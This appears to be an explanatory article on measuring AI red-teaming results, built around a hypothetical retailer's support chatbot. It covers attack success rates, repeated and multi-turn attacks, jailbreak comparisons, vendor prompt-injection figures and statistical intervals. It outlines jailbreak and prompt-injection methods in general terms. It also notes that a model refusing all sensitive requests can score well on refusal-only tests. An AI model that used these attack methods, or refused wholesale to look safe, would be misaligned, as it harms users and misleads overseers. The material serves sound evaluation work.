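# Repeatable Metrics for AI Red Teaming and Their Link to Business Impact

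## What is AI red teaming, and why are its results reported as numbers?

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in ways its owner forbids, to find its weaknesses. The testers may be employees, hired outsiders or programs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, has a fuller definition, in which "flaws" extend well beyond computer security to include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risks of misuse.

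The term "red teaming" comes from Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played their own side. Security professionals adopted it for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*. In August 2023, thousands of visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by revealing a (fake) credit card number.

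People still disagree about how much the term covers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats it as third-party evaluation and as one part of wider software testing. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), but Microsoft has had its own team since 2018. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks aimed at technical risks, while other practitioners stressed catching harmful content before users see it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that the original exercise challenged a design from its earliest conception, whereas many AI companies test only what they have already built. That is a fair complaint about the practice as a whole, but the reported numbers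 come from tests of built systems.

A red-team exercise differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that every model answers under the same scoring. Benchmarks make comparison easy, but according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, they measure only the kinds of harm that people had already thought of when they wrote the questions. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find a kind of harm that nobody had listed, or one that arises only in a particular product. Many teams now use programs to generate the attacks and score the responses, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that this automation blurs the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. Most published red-team numbers come from exercises that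 fall between the two.

AI red teaming also closely resembles conventional penetration testing. In one of the definitions NIST lists for *penetration testing*, evaluators mimic real-world attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. The methods overlap a good deal, but the findings differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video-processing application in which an outdated component let an attacker's crafted file reach internal resources. The flaw was a well-known type, and the product's engineers dealt with it by updating the component and isolating it from the network. When a prompt draws a harmful answer out of a language model, testers know much less. The model's output varies from run to run, so one success doesn't show them how likely the same prompt is to work again. They have little insight into why it worked, or which similar prompts would.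 They may not even agree that the answer was harmful. Because the flaw appears only some of the time, testers need to report how often it appears.

### One test, from goal to rate

Suppose an online retailer's customer-support assistant is a language model that can read customer records and issue refunds, and the retailer wants to know whether a dishonest customer could misuse it. Before testing begins, the testers write a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what access and budget they have, and what counts as success. Here the attacker has an ordinary customer account, can use only the chat window, and gets one try at each objective. The target system is the assistant that customers use, including the model and its instructions, settings, tools and filters. If the retailer changes the filter, it has a new target system, even if the model stays the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues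 warn that attacks on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model miss weaknesses in the rest of the system.

An attack goal is a forbidden outcome that a tester tries to obtain, such as a refund on an order that no longer qualifies or the home address of a different customer. The testers write 200 of these goals. For each goal, a tester sends the assistant one message written to bring about that outcome. This single run of a single attack is an attempt. The testers record the assistant's response, which includes both its reply and anything it did with its tools. A judge then decides whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a written rule (for example, the attempt succeeds if the payment system logged a refund on the order) or another language model that reads the record. The judge finds that 6 of the 200 attempts succeeded,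 which is an attack success rate of 3%.

"Attack success rate" can refer to several quantities. The same assistant would very probably have shown a higher rate with ten tries at each goal instead of one. The judge can also be wrong about whether an attack succeeded.

Nobody at the retailer cares about those 200 conversations for their own sake. The retailer wants to know how often goals of this kind would succeed against the assistant under the conditions in the threat model, if every verdict were correct. Statisticians call such a quantity the estimand: the true value that a measured number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to a drug trial, where the survival rate among the enrolled patients is a plain fact, and the claim that the drug works better for patients in general is an inference from it. For red teaming they write the simplest version of the estimand,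 with one response per goal, as

α = Pr[ s(L(P)) = 1 ]

where P is a goal drawn at random from all the goals of interest, L(P) is the system's response, and s is a perfect criterion of success (an expert ruling on the retailer's refund policy, say). The testers have neither the full population of goals nor s. They have a list of 200 and a judge, and 3% is their estimate of α.

The quality of the estimate depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the extent to which repeating the measurement, or using a second judge, gives the same result. Validity is the extent to which the measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A number can easily be reliable without being valid. Suppose the retailer's judge were a rule that records a success whenever the reply contains the word "refund". Ten people applying it to the same records would agree every time. But the rule would count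 "I can't refund that order" as a breach, and miss a reply of "All done" when the assistant had paid out. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point with a rule that looks for the word "hibiscus".

Real tests go wrong in less obvious ways. *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that a model that refuses every sensitive request, including honest ones, will look excellent on a test that counts only refusals. The retailer could cut its 6 successes to 0 by having the assistant refuse all refunds, which would stop the fraud but also deny refunds to honest customers. *Application* recommends adding harmless requests to the test and counting wrongful refusals as well.

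### Proof of a failure and measurement of a rate

The retailer's test has produced six records of successful attacks and one percentage, which have different uses. Each record proves that a particular failure is possible. One record is enough for an engineer to work out which check was missing and add it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it involves no claim about how often the failure occurs.

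Microsoft's team has done work of both kinds. In one operation, the team got a language model to accept a scammer's objective and connected it to speech software so it could talk with victims. This showed that someone could build an automated scam caller from available parts, but did not show how many people it would deceive. In another operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Repeating the prompts meant the team could estimate how often the generator showed each role as a man or a woman.

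Measuring a failure rate takes more discipline than finding an example because the rate depends on how testers search. Testers looking for failures focus on where they expect them and try variations on attacks that nearly work. This is a good way to find failures, but the share of attempts that succeed then mostly reflects how the testers searched. If the retailer's testers had found their six failures in an afternoon of free experiment, they would have six problems to fix but no meaningful rate to report. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes this kind of unstructured red teaming as useful for exploration but insufficient for standardised measurement. It distinguishes it from structured red teaming, in which a written specification sets the categories of attack, the minimum number of tests in each, their difficulty and the scoring rules.

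Researchers disagree about when even carefully measured attack success rates can be compared. *Red Teaming*, an abstract from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, concludes that they generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison meaningful if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Their position seems more useful for a business. A retailer that reruns the same 200 goals with the same judge after changing one filter has held most things constant, although the judge might still err more often on one version's replies than on the other's.

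### Who asks for the rates

Developers use rates to track a system from one version to the next, and to advertise the result. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted such rates for prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Between Anthropic's models Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the chance that an attacker succeeds at the first attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, and the chance within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. For the best model from any other company, Muse Spark, the chance within 15 attempts was 16.5%. Anthropic published these numbers about its own product, though the test came from an outside security firm, Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That article's headline is based on another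 of Anthropic's results, an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios for agents that operate a web browser, which is limited evidence that the problem is solved.

Buyers would like to compare suppliers by their red teaming results, but suppliers often don't publish figures that allow it. VentureBeat compared the documents released with earlier models and found that OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without showing how attack success rates change over repeated attempts, and that Google described Gemini 3 as improved over its predecessors without giving absolute rates. For the original GPT-5, OpenAI cited more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers, which is a measure of effort. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compared the available figures anyway: 96% of attacks prevented in Anthropic's own tests,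 roughly 20% of attacks successful against GPT-5 in an assessment by Fujitsu, and a score of 0.86 for two older OpenAI models on a test of which instructions take priority. VentureBeat acknowledged that these were different metrics and different attacks, but in the same sentence drew a conclusion about which company's systems were better hardened.

Auditors mostly want to know whether an organisation tests regularly and documents its tests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* has them determine whether technical audits such as red teaming are formalised. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a common method for auditors to check against. They registered a technical specification on red teaming in April 2025. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), its scope includes shared terminology and methods for planning and carrying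 out an assessment.

Insurers probably have the strongest reason to want a number, because they have to set prices. They currently cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards customers claim to have exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. They also cannot wait for a record of past claims to build up, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for models built on past losses to stay predictive. The paper recommends that insurers conduct or require red teaming, and that they set prices using scores from performance evaluations in place of actuarial data.

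Something like this has already begun. Customers of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs can insure their AI agents through a certificate called AIUC-1, which requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to AI News' *ElevenLabs introduces AI agent insurance for enterprise voice AI deployment*. Trout's views call for some caution, because Trout works for AIUC, the start-up behind the certificate, which set out to provide insurance, audits and certification together (Fortune, 2025). In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance adviser Proeve wants the evidence to come from a body that stands between insurer and insured, as a credit rating agency does between lender and borrower. He leaves open whether the right evidence would be testing before deployment or something else, such as monitoring the running system.

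Boards and senior managers have to decide whether to approve a launch, fund a safeguard or accept the remaining risk. They rarely have time to read 200 test records, so they tend to get a percentage instead.

### From a judged attempt to a loss

A percentage may not help them much. Gartner's *AI Risk from Tennessee to Timbuktu* (2026), the announcement of a conference session, claims that the first question after anyone reviews a safety test report on a language model is always "But what does that really mean?" It calls for replacing the "arbitrary scoring" in such reports with the effect on people and on the organisation's bottom line. The speakers were promoting their own method, so this is weak evidence of how common the frustration is, but the retailer's result shows that the complaint has substance.

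The success rate doesn't measure severity, meaning how bad the consequence of a successful attack would be. The rate is 3% whether all six successes were £15 refunds on orders a day past the deadline or each one disclosed a stranger's address and purchase history. Severity depends on how an organisation uses the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of one language model used both to assist with creative writing and to summarise patient records. They recommend that testers start from the possible impacts and work backwards to the attacks that could cause them.

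To turn severity into a yearly loss, the retailer also needs to know how often people will try each kind of attack and what each success would cost. A minor refund trick that spreads on a web forum could cost more in a year than a serious breach that hardly anyone attempts. The full calculation therefore starts with judged attempts, turns them into a success rate, adds a severity for each kind of success, and ends with an estimated loss.

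An error in an early step affects every later one. If the judge was wrong about three of the six successes, the correct rate is 1.5%, and any loss estimate the retailer scaled to the original 3% is twice as large as it should be. The later steps also need facts that red teaming can't supply, such as how many of the retailer's customers would try such an attack.

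## What does an attack success rate measure?

"Attack success rate" can refer to a rate for one attempt per goal, such as the retailer's 3%, or a rate for ten attempts per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed papers on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. They found that the papers often defined the success rate ambiguously and that the code released with them often left out the calculation. They also consider the name misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while the papers usually count goals.

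### Putting probabilities into the threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a more exact threat model than the one the retailer's testers wrote. They call it a probabilistic threat model and write it as

M = (s, D, C)

Here s is the perfect criterion of success from the formula for α. D is the distribution of goals, meaning which goals matter and how often each comes up. C is the conditions: the attacker's method, information and resources, including whether they can tune an attack on the target system itself or must prepare it on another model. For the retailer, s is the refund and privacy policy as an expert would apply it, D is the mix of frauds that dishonest customers would try, and C is one message from an ordinary account.

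Testers also need a rule for turning attempts into a result. They can make one attempt per goal, or make several and count the goal as achieved if any of them works. They can also run many attacks over the whole list of goals and report only the rate of the best one. "Top-1" is a common label in this literature, but some researchers use it for "at least one success per goal" and others for "the single best attack". If testers pick the best attack after seeing the results and report its rate on the same goals, they will tend to overstate how well it would do on new ones.

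Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails this requirement, regardless of how many patients enrolled. Measurement validity means that the list of goals represents D and the judge's verdicts match s. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it can't establish that either requirement is met.

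Running the same procedure twice does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer trains the model on the test questions between the two runs, the second result no longer measures what the first one did. A valid comparison also doesn't always require identical procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but both versions can apply the same definition of toxic speech.

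### Trying again

Suppose a single attempt at some goal succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 2%, that comes to 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100.

A test has many goals, and p differs between them. The success rate within k attempts is the average of the formula over all the goals:

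α(k) = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

where E stands for that average. Putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong answer unless every goal has the same p. Each of the four imaginary systems below fails 2% of single attempts.

| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half the goals succeed 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 17% | 49% |
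| A tenth of the goals succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 2% of the goals always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Extra attempts raise the attack success rate only for goals that attacks achieve some of the time. There are more of these goals when a system's weakness is spread more evenly. For a given single-attempt rate, the rate over any larger number of attempts is highest when p is the same for every goal and lowest when each goal either always succeeds or never does. As the number of attempts grows, the rate approaches the share of goals with any chance of success.

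A single-attempt success rate of 2% is therefore consistent with a rate anywhere from 2% to 87% over 100 attempts. In the last row of the table, retrying gains an attacker nothing, and the retailer has a short list of specific failures to repair. No such list exists in the top row, where an attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Real attackers learn from refusals and change their approach, which can raise p. If a system is set to return the same answer to the same message, resending a failed message will fail again.

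### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues show how this affects published comparisons. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced a jailbreak that varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, they reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an established method that searches for text to add to the request. But for each goal, the new method collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method searched for 500 steps and then collected one response.

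With 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. The new method may be more effective, but the gap between the two rates doesn't show that, because they estimate different quantities. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 candidates the older method produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. When they counted one response per request, the success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average therefore barely changed, but repeated attempts could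 succeed on more requests, as in the upper rows of the table.

A large survey by Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on 8 models. Each jailbreak got about 50 tries per goal, while the baseline, the plain request, was sent only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each to one of the safest models in the survey, under a highly random setting, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the survey had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect that the judges would mostly agree.

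They recommend that anyone who reports "at least one success" for a new jailbreak also show that it beats simple repetition with the same number of tries. A company buying an automated red-teaming tool could reasonably ask its supplier for the same comparison.

### Harmful requests that weren't harmful

The 83% figure has another weakness, because some of the requests were hardly attacks. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that the big providers' policies restrict. When sent once and unaltered, the requests counted as successful between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% or more of the time in some categories. Rates this high mean either that the models were remarkably unsafe or that the requests were not a test of safety.

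Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that complying with many of them would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. One request in the adult-content category, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They examined the ten requests on political activities in detail because Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category as evidence that OpenAI's models ignored an explicit prohibition. Under the policy that OpenAI probably had in force at the time, complying would have been a clear violation for one request, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two. Many of the ten asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, so a model could answer yes and ask for details without writing any of the emails.

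Ten requests in one category can't show how common the problem is across the field, and Chouldechova and colleagues classified the requests themselves. But the error is serious where it occurs, because neither a better judge nor a larger sample will fix a list of goals that doesn't represent what the owner forbids. The retailer's testers can guard against it with little effort by writing next to each goal the rule that the assistant would break.

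Comparing categories is harder still. Nobody has a principled way to make requests in different categories equally difficult, so a system that fails more often on crime than on adult content may have faced easier requests about crime. The comparison does make sense if the goals come from real use, because the rates then estimate how often users' harmful requests of each kind succeed, which an owner might well want to know.

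### Single messages and conversations

Many tests allow the attacker one message per attempt. A real attacker can carry on talking: reword a refused request, split it into innocent-looking pieces or escalate by degrees. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, measured both kinds of attack on 15 commercial models for Cisco. Cisco sells AI security, so it has an interest in showing that models are weak without extra protection. The study covered 2,006 single messages per model and, across all 15 models, 6,986 attacks within 1,456 longer conversations. These are some of the success rates:

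| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The models rank very differently on single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-worst single-turn rate of the 15 models and the best multi-turn rate. It failed about twelve times as often as GPT-5.4 on single messages but about a third as often in conversations. A buyer who expected persistent attackers would have been badly misled by choosing between the two on single-turn results.

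The comparison between the two columns is less reliable, though Conley and Chang also emphasize gaps such as GPT-5.4's ninefold increase. If both tests had pursued the same goals, opened with the same messages, and counted a goal as achieved when any message worked, adding turns could not have lowered the success rate. Yet the rate for all three Amazon models was 26 to 35 percentage points lower in conversations. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns.

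The single-turn and multi-turn rates are counted differently. The multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations in which an attack eventually succeeded could be considerably higher. The topics also seem to differ, with profanity and specialised advice among the single-turn topics and murder and bomb threats among the multi-turn ones. Comparing models on the same rate is much safer than comparing the two rates, because every model faced the same sets of prompts under the same testing setup, according to Cisco's summary.

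Each figure in the multi-turn column is itself an average over several styles of attack. Across all the models, role-play succeeded 29.89% of the time and gradual escalation 20.04%, a modest difference. But within every style, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. A different mix of styles could therefore change a model's overall rate, and perhaps its place in the ranking.

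The two Grok rows differ only in whether the model's reasoning mode was on. In this mode, the model works through a problem before it answers. The multi-turn rate was 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on. This is among the study's cleaner comparisons, since the attacks and the counting stayed the same, but a single case doesn't establish that reasoning makes models safer in general. A rate reported for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is incomplete without the setting. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes the non-reasoning version as the default, so a customer who left the setting alone would have had the more vulnerable version.

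None of these percentages measures how often a deployed product will fail. Conley and Chang tested models without the instructions and filters that a product would normally add, and they deliberately included prompts that had worked before. Chang told Help Net Security that such protective layers reduce the risk without eliminating it. This is plausible, but a seller of protective layers has a commercial interest in saying so.

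### Curves of success against budget

An attack success rate measured at one attack budget is a single point on a curve. The curve plots the share of goals achieved at least once against the attack budget. It starts at the single-attempt rate and can only rise or stay level as the budget grows. The single-attempt rate doesn't show how steeply the curve rises. A flat curve suggests a few fixed weaknesses, while a steep one suggests that persistent attackers will achieve more of their goals.

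Anthropic has published several points on such curves. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against the model had a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every goal had been equally hard, the formula would have turned 4.7% into about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The real curve flattened much earlier, probably because some goals were far harder than others, although the later attempts may also have been too similar to the earlier ones to add much.

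*System Card: Claude Opus 4.6*, published in February 2026, reports attack success rates separately by number of attempts, safeguards and the environment the model works in, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. An organisation that relied on the coding result would underestimate the risk of letting Opus 4.6 operate a desktop.

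An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the number of attempts. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used to compare Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. The benchmark draws on a set of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese news aggregator TechFeed. VentureBeat reports a single-attempt rate of 7.03% for the same model in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, when the attacks came from a Gray Swan tool that adapts to its target. The 7.03% rate is fourteen times the benchmark rate, and a difference in conditions can easily account for that.

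More recent figures from Gray Swan's public tracker measure how often attackers succeed within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, which removes one reason to doubt them, but it also develops tests jointly with Nvidia. The 15 attacks differ from one another, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, so each rate is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks works. That may be quite different from the chance that a single attack works at least once when repeated 15 times.

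A reported success rate can be a percentage of individual attacks even when the method allows many attempts. On a page about its prompt-injection defences, Anthropic explains that an adaptive attacker gets 100 attempts in each test environment, but that the success rate is a percentage of attacks. For Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, the rate was 1.4%, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of environments that the attacker broke into. If every environment were equally hard, the formula implies that this share would be about 76% after 100 attempts in each. If the successes all came from a few very weak environments, it could be close to 1.4%.

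Curves from different years are also hard to compare. TechFeed reports that the benchmark behind the Opus 5 figures replaced an older one that Claude models had almost saturated, meaning they resisted nearly every attack in it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had also saturated commonly used robustness tests, and describes a stronger automated attacker that OpenAI trained in response. Replacing a saturated test is sensible, but the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones. Some of the drop from 33.6% within ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% within 15 for Opus 5 is surely progress, but those numbers alone can't show how much.

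The retailer should use the success rate on its own curve at the number of attempts its controls allow. If it locks an account after five refused requests, it should use the rate at five attempts for an attacker with one account. For an attacker who can open new accounts freely, it should use the rate at many more attempts.

### Effort to first success

The same curve also shows the budget attackers need to achieve a given share of goals, which is a measure of effort. For one goal with a constant p, attackers need an average of 1/p attempts to succeed. At 2%, that is 50 attempts, and half of attackers would succeed within 35.

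The average number of attempts needed to succeed may be undefined across a whole list of goals, because some goals may never succeed. Averaging only over the goals that testers achieved makes the system look weaker than it is, since it leaves out the attacks that the system resisted. A better summary is the number of attempts per goal at which testers have achieved half the goals, or a tenth, reported as "not reached within 100 attempts" if they haven't achieved that share by then. For Opus 4.5, the halfway point is between 10 and 100 attempts. For Opus 5 on the newer benchmark, it is above 15, but how far above is unknown.

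Attempts are a natural unit for automated attacks, where each attempt takes about the same effort. They suit human experts less well, because an expert may think for an hour and then succeed with one message. Hours of expert time are a better unit for them, provided the testers record when each success occurred and how skilled the expert was. OpenAI cited 5,000 hours of outside testing for GPT-5, but that total would be the same even if the testers had found their first serious failure after 20 minutes, so it doesn't show how much effort a successful attack took.

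Expressing effort in money makes manual and automated attacks comparable. Suppose a program needs 35 attempts at 2p each to get a refund from the retailer's assistant, and an expert working by hand needs three hours at £100 an hour. The automated attack costs 70p and the manual one £300. If the refund is worth £15, a thief would profit only from the automated attack.

The calculation changes if the expert finds a reusable attack. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks tailored to one goal from universal ones, which work as a template for many goals. An expert who spends £300 on a universal attack can use it for later refunds at almost no cost, and so can anyone they share it with. Testers who average effort per goal will hide this, because one expensive discovery followed by 50 nearly free successes looks like 51 fairly cheap ones. They should report the cost of finding an attack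 separately from the cost of reusing it.

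## How certain is a measured rate, and how many tests does it take?

The retailer's testers tried 200 of the many goals that dishonest customers might pursue, and 6 attempts succeeded, a rate of 3%. Another 200 goals of the same kind might have produced 3 successes or 10. A confidence interval puts a range around the measured rate to account for this chance variation. If the testers repeated the test many times with new goals and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

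The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for small rates. Write p̂ for the measured rate, n for the number of tests and z for 1.96, the value that gives 95% confidence. The ends of the interval are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If 6 of 200 attempts succeed, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. The result is therefore consistent with an assistant that fails anywhere from about once in 72 attempts to once in 16.

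Reports on language models used to include intervals only rarely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to treat evaluations as experiments and to report a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, with every score. Miller's interval is simpler than Wilson's. It is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the method for tests with thousands of questions but object that with fewer than a few hundred it usually gives intervals that are far too narrow. Red-team results are especially prone to this problem because successes are few. For the retailer, the simple formula gives 0.6% to 5.4%, which is too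 low at both ends, and for a test with no successes it gives an interval of zero width.

An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many. The retailer would need about 1,100 goals to measure a 3% rate to within about one percentage point either way. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends that the interval also allow for the judge's errors.

### Telling two versions apart

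Suppose the retailer's developers rewrite the assistant's instructions, and 12 of 200 attempts succeed against the new version. The measured rate has doubled to 6%, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 10.2%. This overlaps the old version's interval, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the versions is clear, so an interval around the difference is a better test. If the testers used separate goals for the two versions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change then runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 7.1. The new version may well be worse, but the retailer can't be confident that it is.

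Running both versions on the same goals can help, because the testers can then compare the results goal by goal. Goals on which both versions gave the same result carry no information about which is weaker. If the versions were equally weak, each remaining goal would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, and the answer depends on how far the failures coincide:

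| Old version's 6 failures that the new version shares | Goals where only the new version failed | Goals where only the old version failed | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the versions are equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 24% |

In the top row the retailer has reasonable evidence that the rewrite did harm. In the bottom row, pairing has gained it nothing.

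Miller gives a formula for choosing the number of goals in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two versions' results on a goal. In Miller's example, V is 1/9 and δ is three percentage points, so n is 969, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. To detect a rise from 3% to 6%, the retailer would need about 750 goals per version if it used separate sets. With shared goals, and the complete overlap of the table's top row, about 250 would do. These are rough figures, since the formula relies on the same bell curve as Miller's interval.

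Pairing works only if the versions tend to fail on the same goals, and chance can hide that tendency when each goal gets one attempt. Testers can reduce this noise by running each goal several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example of 198 questions that vary widely in difficulty, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Each further repeat helps less, because repeats remove only the randomness in the model's replies, not the luck in choosing the questions. Of the four imaginary systems that each failed 2% of single attempts, repeating a goal would add as much information as testing a new one in the system with equally weak goals, but none in the system with a few goals that always succeed.

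The luck in choosing goals matters when the retailer wants to generalize beyond the goals it tested. In February 2026, NIST published statistical guidance for AI evaluations, AI 800-3. The announcement, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The interval for the population has to be wider, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the population. A retailer checking that an update hasn't reopened 200 known holes can use the narrower interval, but it needs the wider one to estimate how often customers' fraud attempts will succeed.

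### What zero failures show

Suppose the retailer fixes the assistant, writes 300 new goals, and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The retailer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When all n attempts fail, this upper bound is approximately 3/n.

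The Laplace estimate gives a best guess of the rate rather than a bound. For s successes in n tests, it is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so 0 successes in 300 tests gives 1/302, or 0.33%. The method treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before the test, updates those probabilities on the results, and takes the average rate weighted by them. The same updated probabilities give a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.99%, so the estimate and the bound are consistent. An estimate like 0.33% is suitable for forecasting average losses, but promising that the rate is below some limit requires the bound.

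| Tests, no successes | Laplace estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

When no attacks succeed, the estimate depends heavily on its starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more initial weight to rates near 0% and 100% and would halve the retailer's estimate of 0.33%. The upper bound is easier to defend, though it can look discouragingly high. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% if the scenarios count as independent tests.

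The 300 goals also had to be new. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the exact form of this bound, Clopper–Pearson, to limit the share of attacks that a filter misses. It assumes independent draws from a single distribution and reserves separate examples for the final evaluation. A score of 0 out of 200 on the retailer's original goals, after engineers had tuned the filter to stop them, would not support such a bound.

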